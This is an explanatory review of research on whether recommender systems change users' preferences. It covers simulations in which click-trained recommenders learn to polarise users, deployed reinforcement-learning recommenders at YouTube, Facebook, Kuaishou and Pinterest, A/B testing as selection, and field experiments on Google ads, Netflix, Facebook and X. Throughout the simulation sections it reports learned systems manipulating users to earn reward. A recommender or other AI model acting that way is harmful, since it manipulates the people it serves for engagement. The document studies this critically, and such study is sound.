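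It also suggests that tampering gained the recommender very little. The trained recommender first has to work out who the user is, which takes a quarter of the run. Suppose it splits that quarter evenly between left-wing and centrist items, then spends the next quarter on right-wing items and the rest on left-wing ones. By a rough calculation, the strong-left user would click 11.6 times, compared with 10.9 if the recommender skipped the right-wing phase. A difference of 0.7 clicks per run is easy to detect with unlimited simulated users, but much harder with real ones, whose behaviour varies for many other reasons.

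The crude rule also shifts preferences, though. Its ten random picks include about three right-wing items, enough to raise the strong-left user's click rate on left-wing items from 0.40 to about 0.48. By the same kind of calculation, the rule gets at most 11.7 clicks from her, compared with 10 if there were no backlash. Some of its reward therefore comes from accidentally polarising her. The comparison shows that a recommender can do well here without a tampering strategy, but not that leaving users' preferences alone would work as well.

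### A simulation in which clicks did not teach tampering

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by Kasirzadeh and Evans's work, uses deep Q-learning and a more elaborate model of opinion. Each simulated user has a political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and the recommender chooses among seven categories of article, from far left to far right. Articles close to the user's belief pull it towards them, while distant articles push it away. Sparr notes that the evidence on exposure to opposing views is mixed: Bail and colleagues found that such exposure pushed people's opinions further apart, but in a 2021 experiment on Facebook it reduced hostility between the two sides.

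Users in this model become easier to influence as they click more, on the theory that they come to trust the platform. They may leave if they see too many articles they don't click. The recommender gets 1 point per click and loses 1 if the user leaves, over at most 500 recommendations. Its only input is the last 100 recommendations and the responses to them, so it has no direct access to users' beliefs.

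The recommender trained on this reward shifted users' beliefs only a little on average. Its 1,000 test users clicked on 60% of recommendations, compared with 61% for a hand-written rule that sampled each user's tastes for 25 steps and then recommended only their favourite category. Under both systems, however, beliefs clustered in narrow ranges. With the trained recommender, users on the left clustered around −0.5 and users on the right around 0.25, which put the two groups further apart on average but left fewer people at the extremes.

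Recommenders trained on clicks learned to tamper with users' preferences in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation but not in Sparr's. The algorithm could be part of the reason, but the click model offers a simpler explanation. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the user's belief and the article's slant, and on the user's open-mindedness, which is fixed. A far-left user who sees far-left articles clicks as often as an equally open-minded centrist who sees centrist ones, so the recommender gains almost nothing by turning one into the other. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, backlash makes a user click more on articles from one side without clicking less on others, so the changed user yields more reward.

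Sparr's other experiments support this explanation. When only clicks on far-left and far-right articles earned points, the same deep algorithm learned to move people to the extremes. It showed users who leaned slightly left articles close to their views until they clicked regularly, then switched to more extreme ones. It was less effective with users in the centre, nearly half of whom left the platform. A third version earned points only for moderate articles and pulled beliefs towards the middle, though users clicked less often than with the polarising version (51% against 59%). The polarising and moderating versions both needed longer training than the one with the plain reward.

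These runs show that deep Q-learning can discover, from clicks alone, how to change beliefs in several steps when the reward makes it worthwhile. They don't show whether ordinary engagement training produces manipulation, because the designer had in effect rewarded it.

### Copying the winners

The recommenders in both of those simulations planned ahead. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, the recommender only predicted the next click, and the pressure to shift users came from how the developers chose among competing copies of the recommender.

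The simulated world has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender predicts which type of article the user will click and puts one in the top position. The user clicks on something, and two things then change:

- *Loyalty.* That type of user becomes more or less likely to return, depending on how much the type likes the top article.
- *Interest.* That type of user becomes slightly more interested in whatever topic was on top.

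The first produces covariate shift and the second produces concept shift. Krueger and colleagues stress that both shifts are built into the simulation and happen whatever the recommender does. They wanted to know whether changing the training method would make the shifts larger or faster.

The recommender is a small neural network that learns by supervised prediction, so its training doesn't reward it for what users do later. In half of the experiment, Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, in which developers run many learners in parallel and periodically replace the worst with copies of the best. They ran 20 networks, each with its own copy of the audience, and every ten steps replaced the four least accurate with copies of the four most accurate. Population-based training usually also includes random changes to settings such as the learning rate, but they left those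 out.

If one network's recommendations happen to drive away the users who are hardest to predict, that network will have an easier audience and higher accuracy at the next comparison, so population-based training is more likely to copy it. Repeated copying can favour networks that change their audience, even if all of them are myopic. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, population-based training reveals an incentive that was hidden from the individual networks.

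The experiment had 20 trials with the copying and 20 without, using matched random seeds. With the copying, accuracy rose faster and the mix of users changed faster. Users' interests changed both faster and more in total. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience.

More accurate recommenders might cause more drift anyway, since they show people more articles they like, which makes those people more loyal. So Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at the same level of accuracy. The networks from population-based training had caused more drift than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can respond to the incentive. If so, a developer who tested a weak prototype and found no extra drift could be falsely reassured.

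However, drift can itself raise accuracy, so two networks may have the same score for different reasons. The result suggests that population-based training produced networks whose accuracy came more from changes in the audience. It doesn't show what the networks had learned about the effects of their recommendations.

The pattern held as long as the simulation began with a roughly even mix of user types and loyalty changed faster than interests (at rates of 0.03 and 0.003 in the main experiment). Krueger and colleagues conjecture that interests have to change slowly because each change forces the networks to relearn their predictions, which would outweigh any benefit from shaping the audience.

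### Drift without planning or selection

Users' preferences can drift even when nothing in the training rewards changing them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modeled a user's interest as a dynamical system, a quantity that changes over time according to a fixed rule. They called the system degenerate if interest went to an extreme. They found sufficient conditions for this under several possible rules, then simulated the system with some classic bandit algorithms.

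*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) says the result shows that such loops are intrinsic to recommender systems. This overstates the result, which holds only under the stated conditions. The paper also says that random exploration and a large pool of candidate items slow the process. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects to another assumption in Jiang and colleagues' model, that users and items are independent of each other. Most recommenders exploit similarities between them.

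A second group of simulations tests whether users' behaviour becomes more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates a recommender that learns from behaviour already influenced by earlier recommendations. The simulated users became more alike in what they consumed, without a corresponding gain in the value they got from it. Researchers can measure that gain in a simulation because they set how much each user values each item.

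This kind of homogenisation can happen without any change in preferences. Two people may buy the same novel because both saw it at the top of a list, and still have quite different tastes.

The 2025 retail simulation *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* found that whether recommendations make shoppers' purchases more alike depends heavily on the algorithm. It used Amazon purchase records from 2,191 people and retrained each recommender every simulated month for two years. As shoppers went from ignoring the recommendations to following them every time, the overlap between their purchase histories rose by up to 110% with LightGCN but fell by up to 33% with NeuMF. NeuMF was also the most accurate algorithm tested, so good predictions did not require making shoppers more alike.

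The model's main assumption is that shoppers who ignore the recommendations choose from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are things they have often bought and 20% are unfamiliar. The model leaves out prices, brand loyalty and the appeal of novelty.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to music listening on Last.fm and tracked how consumption changed within each run. Over the two simulated years, each person's consumption became less diverse, meaning less evenly spread over different items. This happened with all eight recommenders tested and however often people followed the recommendations. At the end of the runs, however, the Last.fm listeners who had followed recommendations more often had more diverse consumption than those who had followed them less often. Barlacchi and colleagues call this apparent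 increase illusory because diversity was falling over time at every level of use.

Comparing the ends of runs with different levels of recommender use is more useful for judging what the recommender did to people. One of the levels tested was zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. If consumption narrows even then, the recommender can't be the whole cause, and the habits programmed into the simulated shoppers and listeners are an obvious candidate. Listeners who followed recommendations ended up with broader listening than those who never did. On Amazon, the differences were small and varied with the algorithm.

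A change in people's behaviour while they use a recommender may have an unrelated cause, or the recommender may have caused it as a side effect of ordinary prediction, and in neither case is it user tampering.

### What the programmed users decide

Princeton CITP's *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, a post that introduces an open-source simulation tool, describes any such result as being about a model, not a real platform. But simulation lets researchers isolate one variable and see its effect.

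Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is enough to show that algorithms *can* learn user tampering. Their recommender was rewarded only for clicks and was not instructed to polarise anyone. If users react to opposing articles the way the simulated users do, Q-learning finds the strategy and applies it to new users. A recommender can therefore manipulate people even if its designers did not intend it to.

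Running the simulation more often can't show whether real users react in that way. The 10,000 test runs per user leave little doubt about what the policy does, but they all use the same backlash rule. The choice of rule can change the results a lot. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching from one standard model of user choice to another significantly altered the predicted diversity of what people consumed.

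Kasirzadeh and Evans expect their result to extend beyond politics. They suggest that if a drinks company's adverts feature people playing basketball, a recommender might learn to show someone basketball posts first, then the advert once the person is interested in the sport. This would increase total clicks only if the new interest lasted until the advert appeared and led to enough extra clicks to make up for those lost while building it.

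## Are deployed recommenders trained in ways that create the incentive?

Some deployed recommenders are trained in ways that create an incentive to shift users' preferences. YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou have described live systems whose training rewards what users do after they have responded to the current item. Kuaishou's newer recommender is rewarded for each video separately. But engineers choose between versions of both kinds of system by testing them on users, and those tests can favour a version that shifts users' preferences even if its training created no incentive to do so.

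### YouTube and Facebook

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that ran in production at YouTube. It was one of many candidate generators, which pick videos for a separate model to rank. The engineers trained it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a recommendation more likely the more reward has followed it. The reward reflected several kinds of user activity, with weights the paper doesn't give, and was zero for a video the user didn't click. Each video got credit for rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours.

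The system also kept a list of numbers summarizing each user's interests, which it updated as the user watched. So recommendations affected interests in YouTube's model, as they do in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, where an added arrow shows this effect. But training credited each video with whatever had followed it in the logs, and the system didn't use the summary to predict what a user would want ten videos later.

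Two shortcuts in the training would have made user tampering harder to learn. The engineers left out videos that users ignored, because they assumed that unnoticed videos don't affect users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's left-wing users mostly ignored the right-wing articles that polarised them, so this training would have discarded most of the evidence of that effect. The engineers also had to train on logs from older recommenders. Their correction for this ignored that a new recommender would lead users into different states, because including that made the estimates too noisy.

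The largest improvement in the paper raised the time people spent watching by 0.85%. This gain came from correcting for the fact that YouTube recommends several videos at once. It didn't come from looking hours ahead, since the old and new versions had the same reward and looked equally far ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains in the paper can't be added up, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

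Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send people notifications. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, explain that the older models predicted clicks and other responses to each notification, which missed effects that appeared long after the decision. The new system used deep Q-learning to make the decision from features of the person and the notification. Its reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, with a penalty for each notification sent. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity but don't give its size or the discount factor. The training data for a related system, which notified the administrators of Facebook pages, spanned several weeks.

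Horizon, the platform behind both systems, included a check for engineers to run before training. It tested whether the system's actions changed any feature of the state that also predicted reward. If there was no such feature, the problem was a bandit problem. The check closely resembles Everitt and colleagues' test for an instrumental control incentive. In a problem that passed Facebook's check, the system might therefore earn more reward by influencing something about the user, though this could be as mundane as how many notifications she had already received that morning.

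### Systems described since 2023

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou that optimises retention directly. It is trained to minimise the time between a user's leaving the app and opening it again, added up over all later sessions. Each gap counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, so the fifteenth still counts about half as much as the first. The system also gets some reward for immediate watch time and interactions. Its state includes the user's profile and past behaviour.

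The system has only coarse control over what people see, through eight weights that determine how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and so on count in the ranking. It could learn that a certain mix keeps people coming back, but it can't directly promote a topic. Counting later returns as well as the next one helped only a little. In a simulator built from usage logs, a basic version of the system brought users back after 2.00 days on average when it counted only the next return, and after 1.96 days when it included later ones with a discount factor of 0.9.

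Kuaishou's newer recommender, OneRec, generates recommendations in roughly the way a language model generates text. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate neural network that scores each proposed video, based on clicks, long views, likes and other responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the recommender to propose videos with higher scores. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) adds rewards from real feedback. The reward is +1 if the user watched a video for unusually long compared with other videos of that length she has watched, and −1 if she pressed "dislike".

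Both versions use a long viewing history, which gives them detailed information about the user, but neither version's reward for a video counts what she watches the next day. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about OneRec's original training, which achieves consistency with the scoring model but doesn't optimise long-term reward. So you can't infer a system's planning horizon from its use of reinforcement learning.

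*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes models for Pinterest, a site where people save and browse images. The models are trained mostly by supervised prediction, but they also predict later behaviour, including a discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow in the same session. To choose such signals, the team looked for behaviour that came before a lasting change in the user. They took people who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, and tried to predict who would be active at least three days a week for the next two. About 4% made that change.

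One of Pinterest's rewards comes close to creating an incentive to shift preferences. It doubles the training weight of images outside a user's established interests that she engaged with, to help people develop new uses for the site. In a live test, the share of weekly users with two or more uses rose by 0.18%. Some of them may already have had the second interest, in which case Pinterest only discovered it. Another Pinterest system, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), ranks images by how likely the user is to save and revisit them.

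| System | How far the reward looks | Status when described | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube candidate generator, 2018 | 4–10 hours | In production | Watch time +0.85% |
| Facebook notifications, 2018 | Not stated | Replaced older models for some notifications | No figure |
| Kuaishou retention system, 2023 | All later sessions, discounted by 0.95 | "Fully launched" | App opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2% |
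| Kuaishou OneRec, 2025 | One video | About 25% of requests | Time in app +0.54% (main app) and +1.24% (Lite), of which reinforcement learning contributed roughly 0.2 points |
| Pinterest, 2026 | Rest of the session, discount not stated | Live on four parts of the site | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% |

The 2018 papers don't show what YouTube or Facebook runs today, and Kuaishou may have replaced its 2023 system. Direct evidence from 2026 covers a few companies besides Pinterest. *GenRec* (2026) reports that the online shop JD has fully deployed a recommender tuned by reinforcement learning. In a live test, the recommender raised clicks by 9.5% with the tuning and 8.5% without it. Kuaishou's Brazilian app was using OneRec as its standard system when *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) tested a variant against it.

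Many published methods have no record of deployment. Matveev and colleagues' recommender maximises reward over a whole listening session, but they tested it only on recorded data from a music service. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards from a fixed model that scores the next item, and it reports results on public benchmarks.

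### A/B tests as a slower optimiser

Before launching a new version of its recommender, a company usually runs an A/B test. It gives the new version to a random group of users, keeps a comparison group on the old one, and measures the difference. Engineers keep the version that does better and start on the next change. Over the years, this repeated selection also acts as an optimiser, much like population-based training, except that people, rather than an algorithm, copy the better versions.

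Suppose two versions of a news app both maximise the next click. One happens to show slightly more serials, and its users gradually get into the habit of returning for the next part. After a month they open the app more often than the other version's users, so the company launches that version. The company has then selected the version that changed its users, even though both versions optimise only for the next click.

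The selection can work this way because each version keeps the same users throughout the test, so it benefits from any change it causes in them. Companies also judge the versions on longer-run measures than the ones they train on. Taobao, a Chinese online shop, updates its search-suggestion system daily using rewards based on clicks, but *AIGQ* (2026) also reports that the system raised seven-day retention by 3.73%.

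The tests can pick up very small effects. In *PROMISE* (2026), Kuaishou gave each version to about 20 million users and detected a 0.12% rise in time spent in the app. Tests this large weaken Freitas-Groff's objection that the gain from changing users might get lost in the noise. A gain too small for a recommender to find in training could still determine which version the company launches.

However, a test can reward only changes whose benefits appear before it ends. The *PROMISE* test lasted seven days, and Pinterest's tests typically lasted three or four weeks. Cai and colleagues followed their users for more than 100 days. The gain in app opens grew steadily until day 80, rose sharply until day 100 and then levelled off. They take this growth as a sign that training was working, but slowly changing habits could also produce it, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.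 Either way, a one-week test would have missed most of the gain.

Pinterest revised one change to its recommender because of how it affected users' long-run behaviour. The team had launched a penalty for images that people opened and abandoned within a second. The home feed's overall short-run numbers improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less. The engineers cut the threshold to half a second for those users, and the new version raised retention among both less active and more active users.

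Selection by A/B test is also much cruder than the copying in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. A company can run only a limited number of tests, and the winner usually differs from the loser in ways unrelated to changing users' preferences. The company papers show that this kind of selection is possible, but not that any version won because it changed what its users wanted.

### What a small test misses

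The size of the test group causes a separate problem, which running the test for longer may not solve. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, work at the games platform Roblox. They define the bias as

$$\text{Bias}(\rho) = \tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho) - \tau^\star,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of users who get the new version, $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)$ is the effect that the test measures and $\tau^\star$ is the effect of switching the whole platform. The two can differ because the old version still shapes most of what happens on the platform during a small test, including what creators make, which items become popular and what data the models learn from.

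In Zheng and Zhao's first example, a thumbnail redesign had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive effect afterwards, possibly because creators had adapted their images to it. In their second, changes to ranking algorithms produced larger gains after launch than before. The paper gives no effect sizes, and other things may have changed in the meantime. Still, both examples suggest that small tests tend to understate the effect of a new version.

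The same could be true of its effect on users' tastes. When YouTube tested its REINFORCE system, the test groups were so small that almost all the training data came from users of the old version. A new version tested this way learns very little from the users it has changed until it launches, after which it learns from them every day.

A recommender can perform much better when it is trained on responses to its own recommendations. Facebook's new notification system at first performed about as well as the old one, then outperformed it as engineers retrained it daily on data it had generated. In OneRec-V2's tests, training on feedback to the older system's recommendations alone reduced the number of videos viewed in Kuaishou's main app by 0.9%, while training that also included feedback to OneRec's own recommendations increased it by 0.7%. These gains probably come mainly from better data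 about what users already like, but a recommender would need the same data to learn that changing users' preferences increases its reward.

Zheng and Zhao suggest either training each version only on data from its own users, which they say can be prohibitively expensive, or including a phase in which half the users get each version.

### Clickbait and satisfaction

Companies also have reasons to lengthen the horizon that are unrelated to changing users' tastes. YouTube moved from clicks towards watch time in 2012, partly because counting clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. With a longer horizon, a recommender gains less from clickbait, but it also has more time to gain from a slow change in users' tastes.

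Some rewards have aims other than increasing engagement. Pinterest discourages clickbait by penalizing images that users quickly abandon. OneRec's developers reduced the reward for videos from viral content farms once these exceeded a set share, which cut the videos' exposure by 9.59% without reducing watch time.

YouTube also surveys viewers about how satisfied they were and trains models to predict their answers. This differs substantially from counting clicks, because a viewer can report regretting a video that she watched to the end. The incentive to change users remains, though, because a viewer whose preferences have shifted will answer according to her new preferences. Company papers also use "satisfaction" loosely. Chen and colleagues say they want to improve long-term satisfaction, but the signs of it they mention are clicks and watch time.

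Outsiders can't see how much weight these signals carry against watch time, or which results decide a launch. Companies also choose which experiments to publish. They could test for lasting changes in taste by moving users of a winning version back to the old one and checking whether they still click on different things from the comparison group. But the published results cover engagement and retention while the new version was running.

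## Have deployed recommenders changed what people want?

The clearest public evidence that a deployed ranking system changed its users comes from Google, which found that people click on search ads more readily after seeing good ads and less readily after seeing bad ones. The evidence is weaker for social media feeds, which are the main source of concern. Turning on X's algorithmic feed shifted users' political opinions, but turning off the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on users' opinions. None of these feed experiments cleanly separated a change in people's tastes from a change in what they saw.

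### What a direct test needs

Suppose a news app gives one random group of readers a feed full of politics for three months and gives another group the usual mix. The first group will click on more politics, but that could be only because the app offers them more of it. If they still click on more politics once both groups see the same articles, the political feed must have changed something about those readers.

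Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this stretch of identical treatment a post-period. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer can't replace it, because the immediate effect of the new version drifts with the season and with other updates, and this drift can be larger than the change in users. Hohnhold and colleagues tried to correct for the drift with statistical models and found this basically impossible. They also treat both groups identically for a while before the test to check that the groups start out alike.

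Researchers can also measure preferences outside the feed, for example with a survey. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Freitas-Groff proposed one such test of Russell's claim: expose one group to a recommender, keep another group away from it, then put both in the same environment and see whether the first group had become more predictable. Freitas-Groff noted that this wouldn't show whether the group's tastes had changed or only its information.

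If the feed is personalised, the news app can return both groups to the same software and still show them different items, because the software has learned from three months of their clicks and may keep showing the first group more politics. A clean test would show everyone the same items or erase what the recommender learned during the experiment.

### Learning to ignore ads

People learn to skip ads if they keep seeing bad ones, and to look at ads if they see good ones. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on Google's search ads, call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness. The ad system chooses and ranks items, as a recommender does, and Google gains when people click on them, but it isn't a recommender in the usual sense because a search ad responds to a query.

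Their experiments usually lasted about three months. They varied how many ads appeared on the results page and how Google ranked them, then measured in a post-period whether people's willingness to click had changed.

To follow the change over time, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second group that got the new version but consisted of different people each day, who had spent almost all their time on the old version. On any given day, both groups therefore saw the same kind of page and differed only in what they had seen before. In all ten ad system changes they plotted, people's willingness to click moved at about the same rate towards a new level and settled there.

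According to *Focus on the Long-Term*, the full report of these experiments, the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked determined the direction of the change. Quality here means how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they led to were. The effect was strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years.

Google identified people by browser cookies, so the results might reflect something odd about people who rarely delete them. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely, because it wouldn't explain why ad quality predicts the effect so well.

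Google measured an induced preference shift if "preference" means whatever hidden state drives choice at the moment. Under a stricter definition, people changed only their beliefs about whether the ads were worth looking at. The experiments gave no evidence that anyone came to want different products.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many recommenders display a predicted rating next to each film or product. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, describes three laboratory experiments that tested whether these predictions influence people's own ratings. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, appeared in 2013.

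In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Before it began, the researchers gave some of them a made-up prediction, supposedly from a recommender, that they would rate it 4.5 stars out of 5, and gave others a made-up prediction of 1.5 stars. The first group gave the episode 3.48 stars on average and the second gave it 2.78, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. People who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

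In the second experiment, the researchers took a real algorithm's predictions for shows the 197 participants hadn't seen, and raised or lowered some of the predictions by 1.5 stars. Participants shown raised predictions rated the shows about half a star (0.53 standard deviations) higher than those shown lowered ones. Showing the algorithm's true prediction made no difference compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by 0.35 points for every point the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction.

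Two results cast doubt on whether the predictions changed anyone's taste. Some people in the sitcom experiment saw the prediction only after the episode had ended, and it affected their ratings about as much as when people saw it beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction probably influences people when they choose a rating, not while they watch. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap shrank to a quarter of a star and was no longer statistically significant. People seem to treat a prediction from a trusted system as a hint about the right answer.

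A follow-up by the same team, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Part of the bias arose because the prediction and the answer used compatible scales.

The researchers collected each rating right after the episode or joke and didn't ask again later, so the experiments can't show a lasting change. They do show how a recommender can corrupt its own training data. If people's ratings drift towards its predictions, the predictions look more accurate than they are, and the recommender then trains on the distorted ratings.

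### What Netflix's recommendations change

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, estimated how much its recommender affects what people watch in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026). They fitted a model to the choices of two million users in the United States among about 7,000 titles. In the model, recommending a title adds a bonus to its appeal. They checked the model with an experiment that randomly promoted or demoted categories of titles. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the switching they observed.

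According to the model, engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended whatever was most popular, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

Zielnicki and colleagues also compared people who get a recommendation for a title with average users who don't. The first group is much more likely to watch it, and the model divides the difference into three parts:

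- *Selection* accounts for 51.3%. These people were more likely to watch the title anyway.
- *Exposure* accounts for 6.8%. This is the effect that the recommendation would have on an average user.
- *Targeting* accounts for 41.9%. This is the extra effect that the recommendation has because it goes to people who respond to it more strongly.

These are effects on choice. In the model, the bonus reflects that a recommendation can bring a title to mind and lead the viewer to believe it is probably a good match. Neither effect requires a change in taste, and the bonus disappears when the title leaves the homepage.

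The model allows tastes to change over time. It estimates each user's current preferences from what she has watched, so if she watches a recommended thriller, the model may predict that she will choose more thrillers. But the thriller may have given her a taste for the genre, or watching it may have revealed a taste she already had. Zielnicki and colleagues wanted to track preferences as they evolve and didn't try to separate these explanations. They also decline to say precisely how much the recommendations are worth to users.

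### Turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

The largest feed experiments measured political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months during the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*).

Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

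Guess discussed two related experiments on the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Showing people less from politically like-minded sources on Facebook didn't change their attitudes, and neither did removing reshared posts.

These null results are informative because the researchers substantially changed what people saw and asked about their attitudes in surveys outside the feed. But they took the algorithm away from people who had already been using it. If it had shaped their views over several years, three months without it might not undo that.

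### Turning the algorithm on and off on X

X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the effects of switching from either feed to the other, without the company's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid 4,965 active users in the United States to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

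The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the three political opinion measures mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin answers, and asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 0.140* | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111* | 0.035 |
| Belief that the investigations into Trump were unacceptable | 0.083* | 0.000 |
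| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.123* | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | −0.004 | 0.002 |
| Low wellbeing | 0.033 | 0.010 |

Among users who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents.

Turning the algorithm off didn't reverse the shift. On an index of all the political opinion questions, turning it on had an effect of 0.124 and turning it off an effect of 0.017. The reported P value for the second effect implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. That interval excludes a reversal even a third as large as the original effect, so the null result isn't just due to a small sample.

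Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people followed can explain the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news outlets. Among users who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. People still see posts from the accounts they follow when they return to the chronological feed. The researchers calculated that the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed would be nine percentage points higher for people who had been switched to the algorithm.

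X's algorithm changed opinions, which the researchers measured outside the feed, but this doesn't show that it changed tastes. People saw different posts and may have drawn different conclusions from them. Following an activist is better evidence of taste, but a user may have always liked that kind of commentary and only just found the account. The researchers also surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks on the assigned feed, so the results don't show how long the opinions would have lasted.

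People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to the algorithm. They were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

The pattern doesn't fit Russell's story very well either. X's algorithm gave conservative posts a larger share of the political content for both Democrats and everyone else, and it didn't make people more hostile to the other party. If it had made each user more extreme in their own direction, Democrats should have moved left, but their views hardly changed.

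### Other evidence on feeds

Gauthier and colleagues cite a separate experiment on X that used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. The change in ranking affected how people felt about the two parties. Because the researchers designed that ranking themselves, the result shows that a feed can have this effect but not whether X's own algorithm does.

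Other researchers have paid people to leave a platform completely. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving it in 2020 reduced self-reported support for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving also removed friends' posts, groups and everything else on the site, so these experiments can't isolate the recommender's effect.

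Gauthier and colleagues report that earlier studies of YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a recommender shows people ever more of one point of view. This finding is about which videos YouTube shows people, so it is only indirect evidence of how the videos affect them.

A team including Smitha Milli compared people's immediate reactions to two sets of posts on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would show each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts that the user followed. Pandey and Milli report that the algorithm's tweets were angrier and more partisan, and left readers with a worse view of the other political side. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political tweets.

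This experiment measured reactions within a single sitting, so it provides no evidence about lasting change. But it shows that an engagement-trained feed can be full of things people would rather not see, even if their tastes haven't changed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that people keep using such feeds because their preferences are inconsistent. Someone can scroll on impulse every night and regret it every morning for years without either the impulse or the regret changing.

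### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign meant to get people to put down their phones. In the spring of 2022, a Chinese short-video platform had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

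The campaign backfired. During the campaign, users in the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

After the campaign, both groups returned to the same ranking rule. In Google's ad experiments, a difference at this stage counts as a change in the users, but Luo and colleagues think that here the recommender had changed. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little data on their interest. Their response to the clip supplied that data, and the recommender then gave them a better feed.

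They give several pieces of evidence for this explanation:

- After the campaign, the recommender showed more videos from categories that had previously gone together with celebrity content, such as games, anime and sport.
- People also watched a larger share of the videos it recommended, but this increase was spread across almost all categories. If the clips had worked like adverts for celebrity content, it should have been concentrated in related ones.
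- Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, didn't change. If people had become more attached to the platform in general, it probably would have risen.

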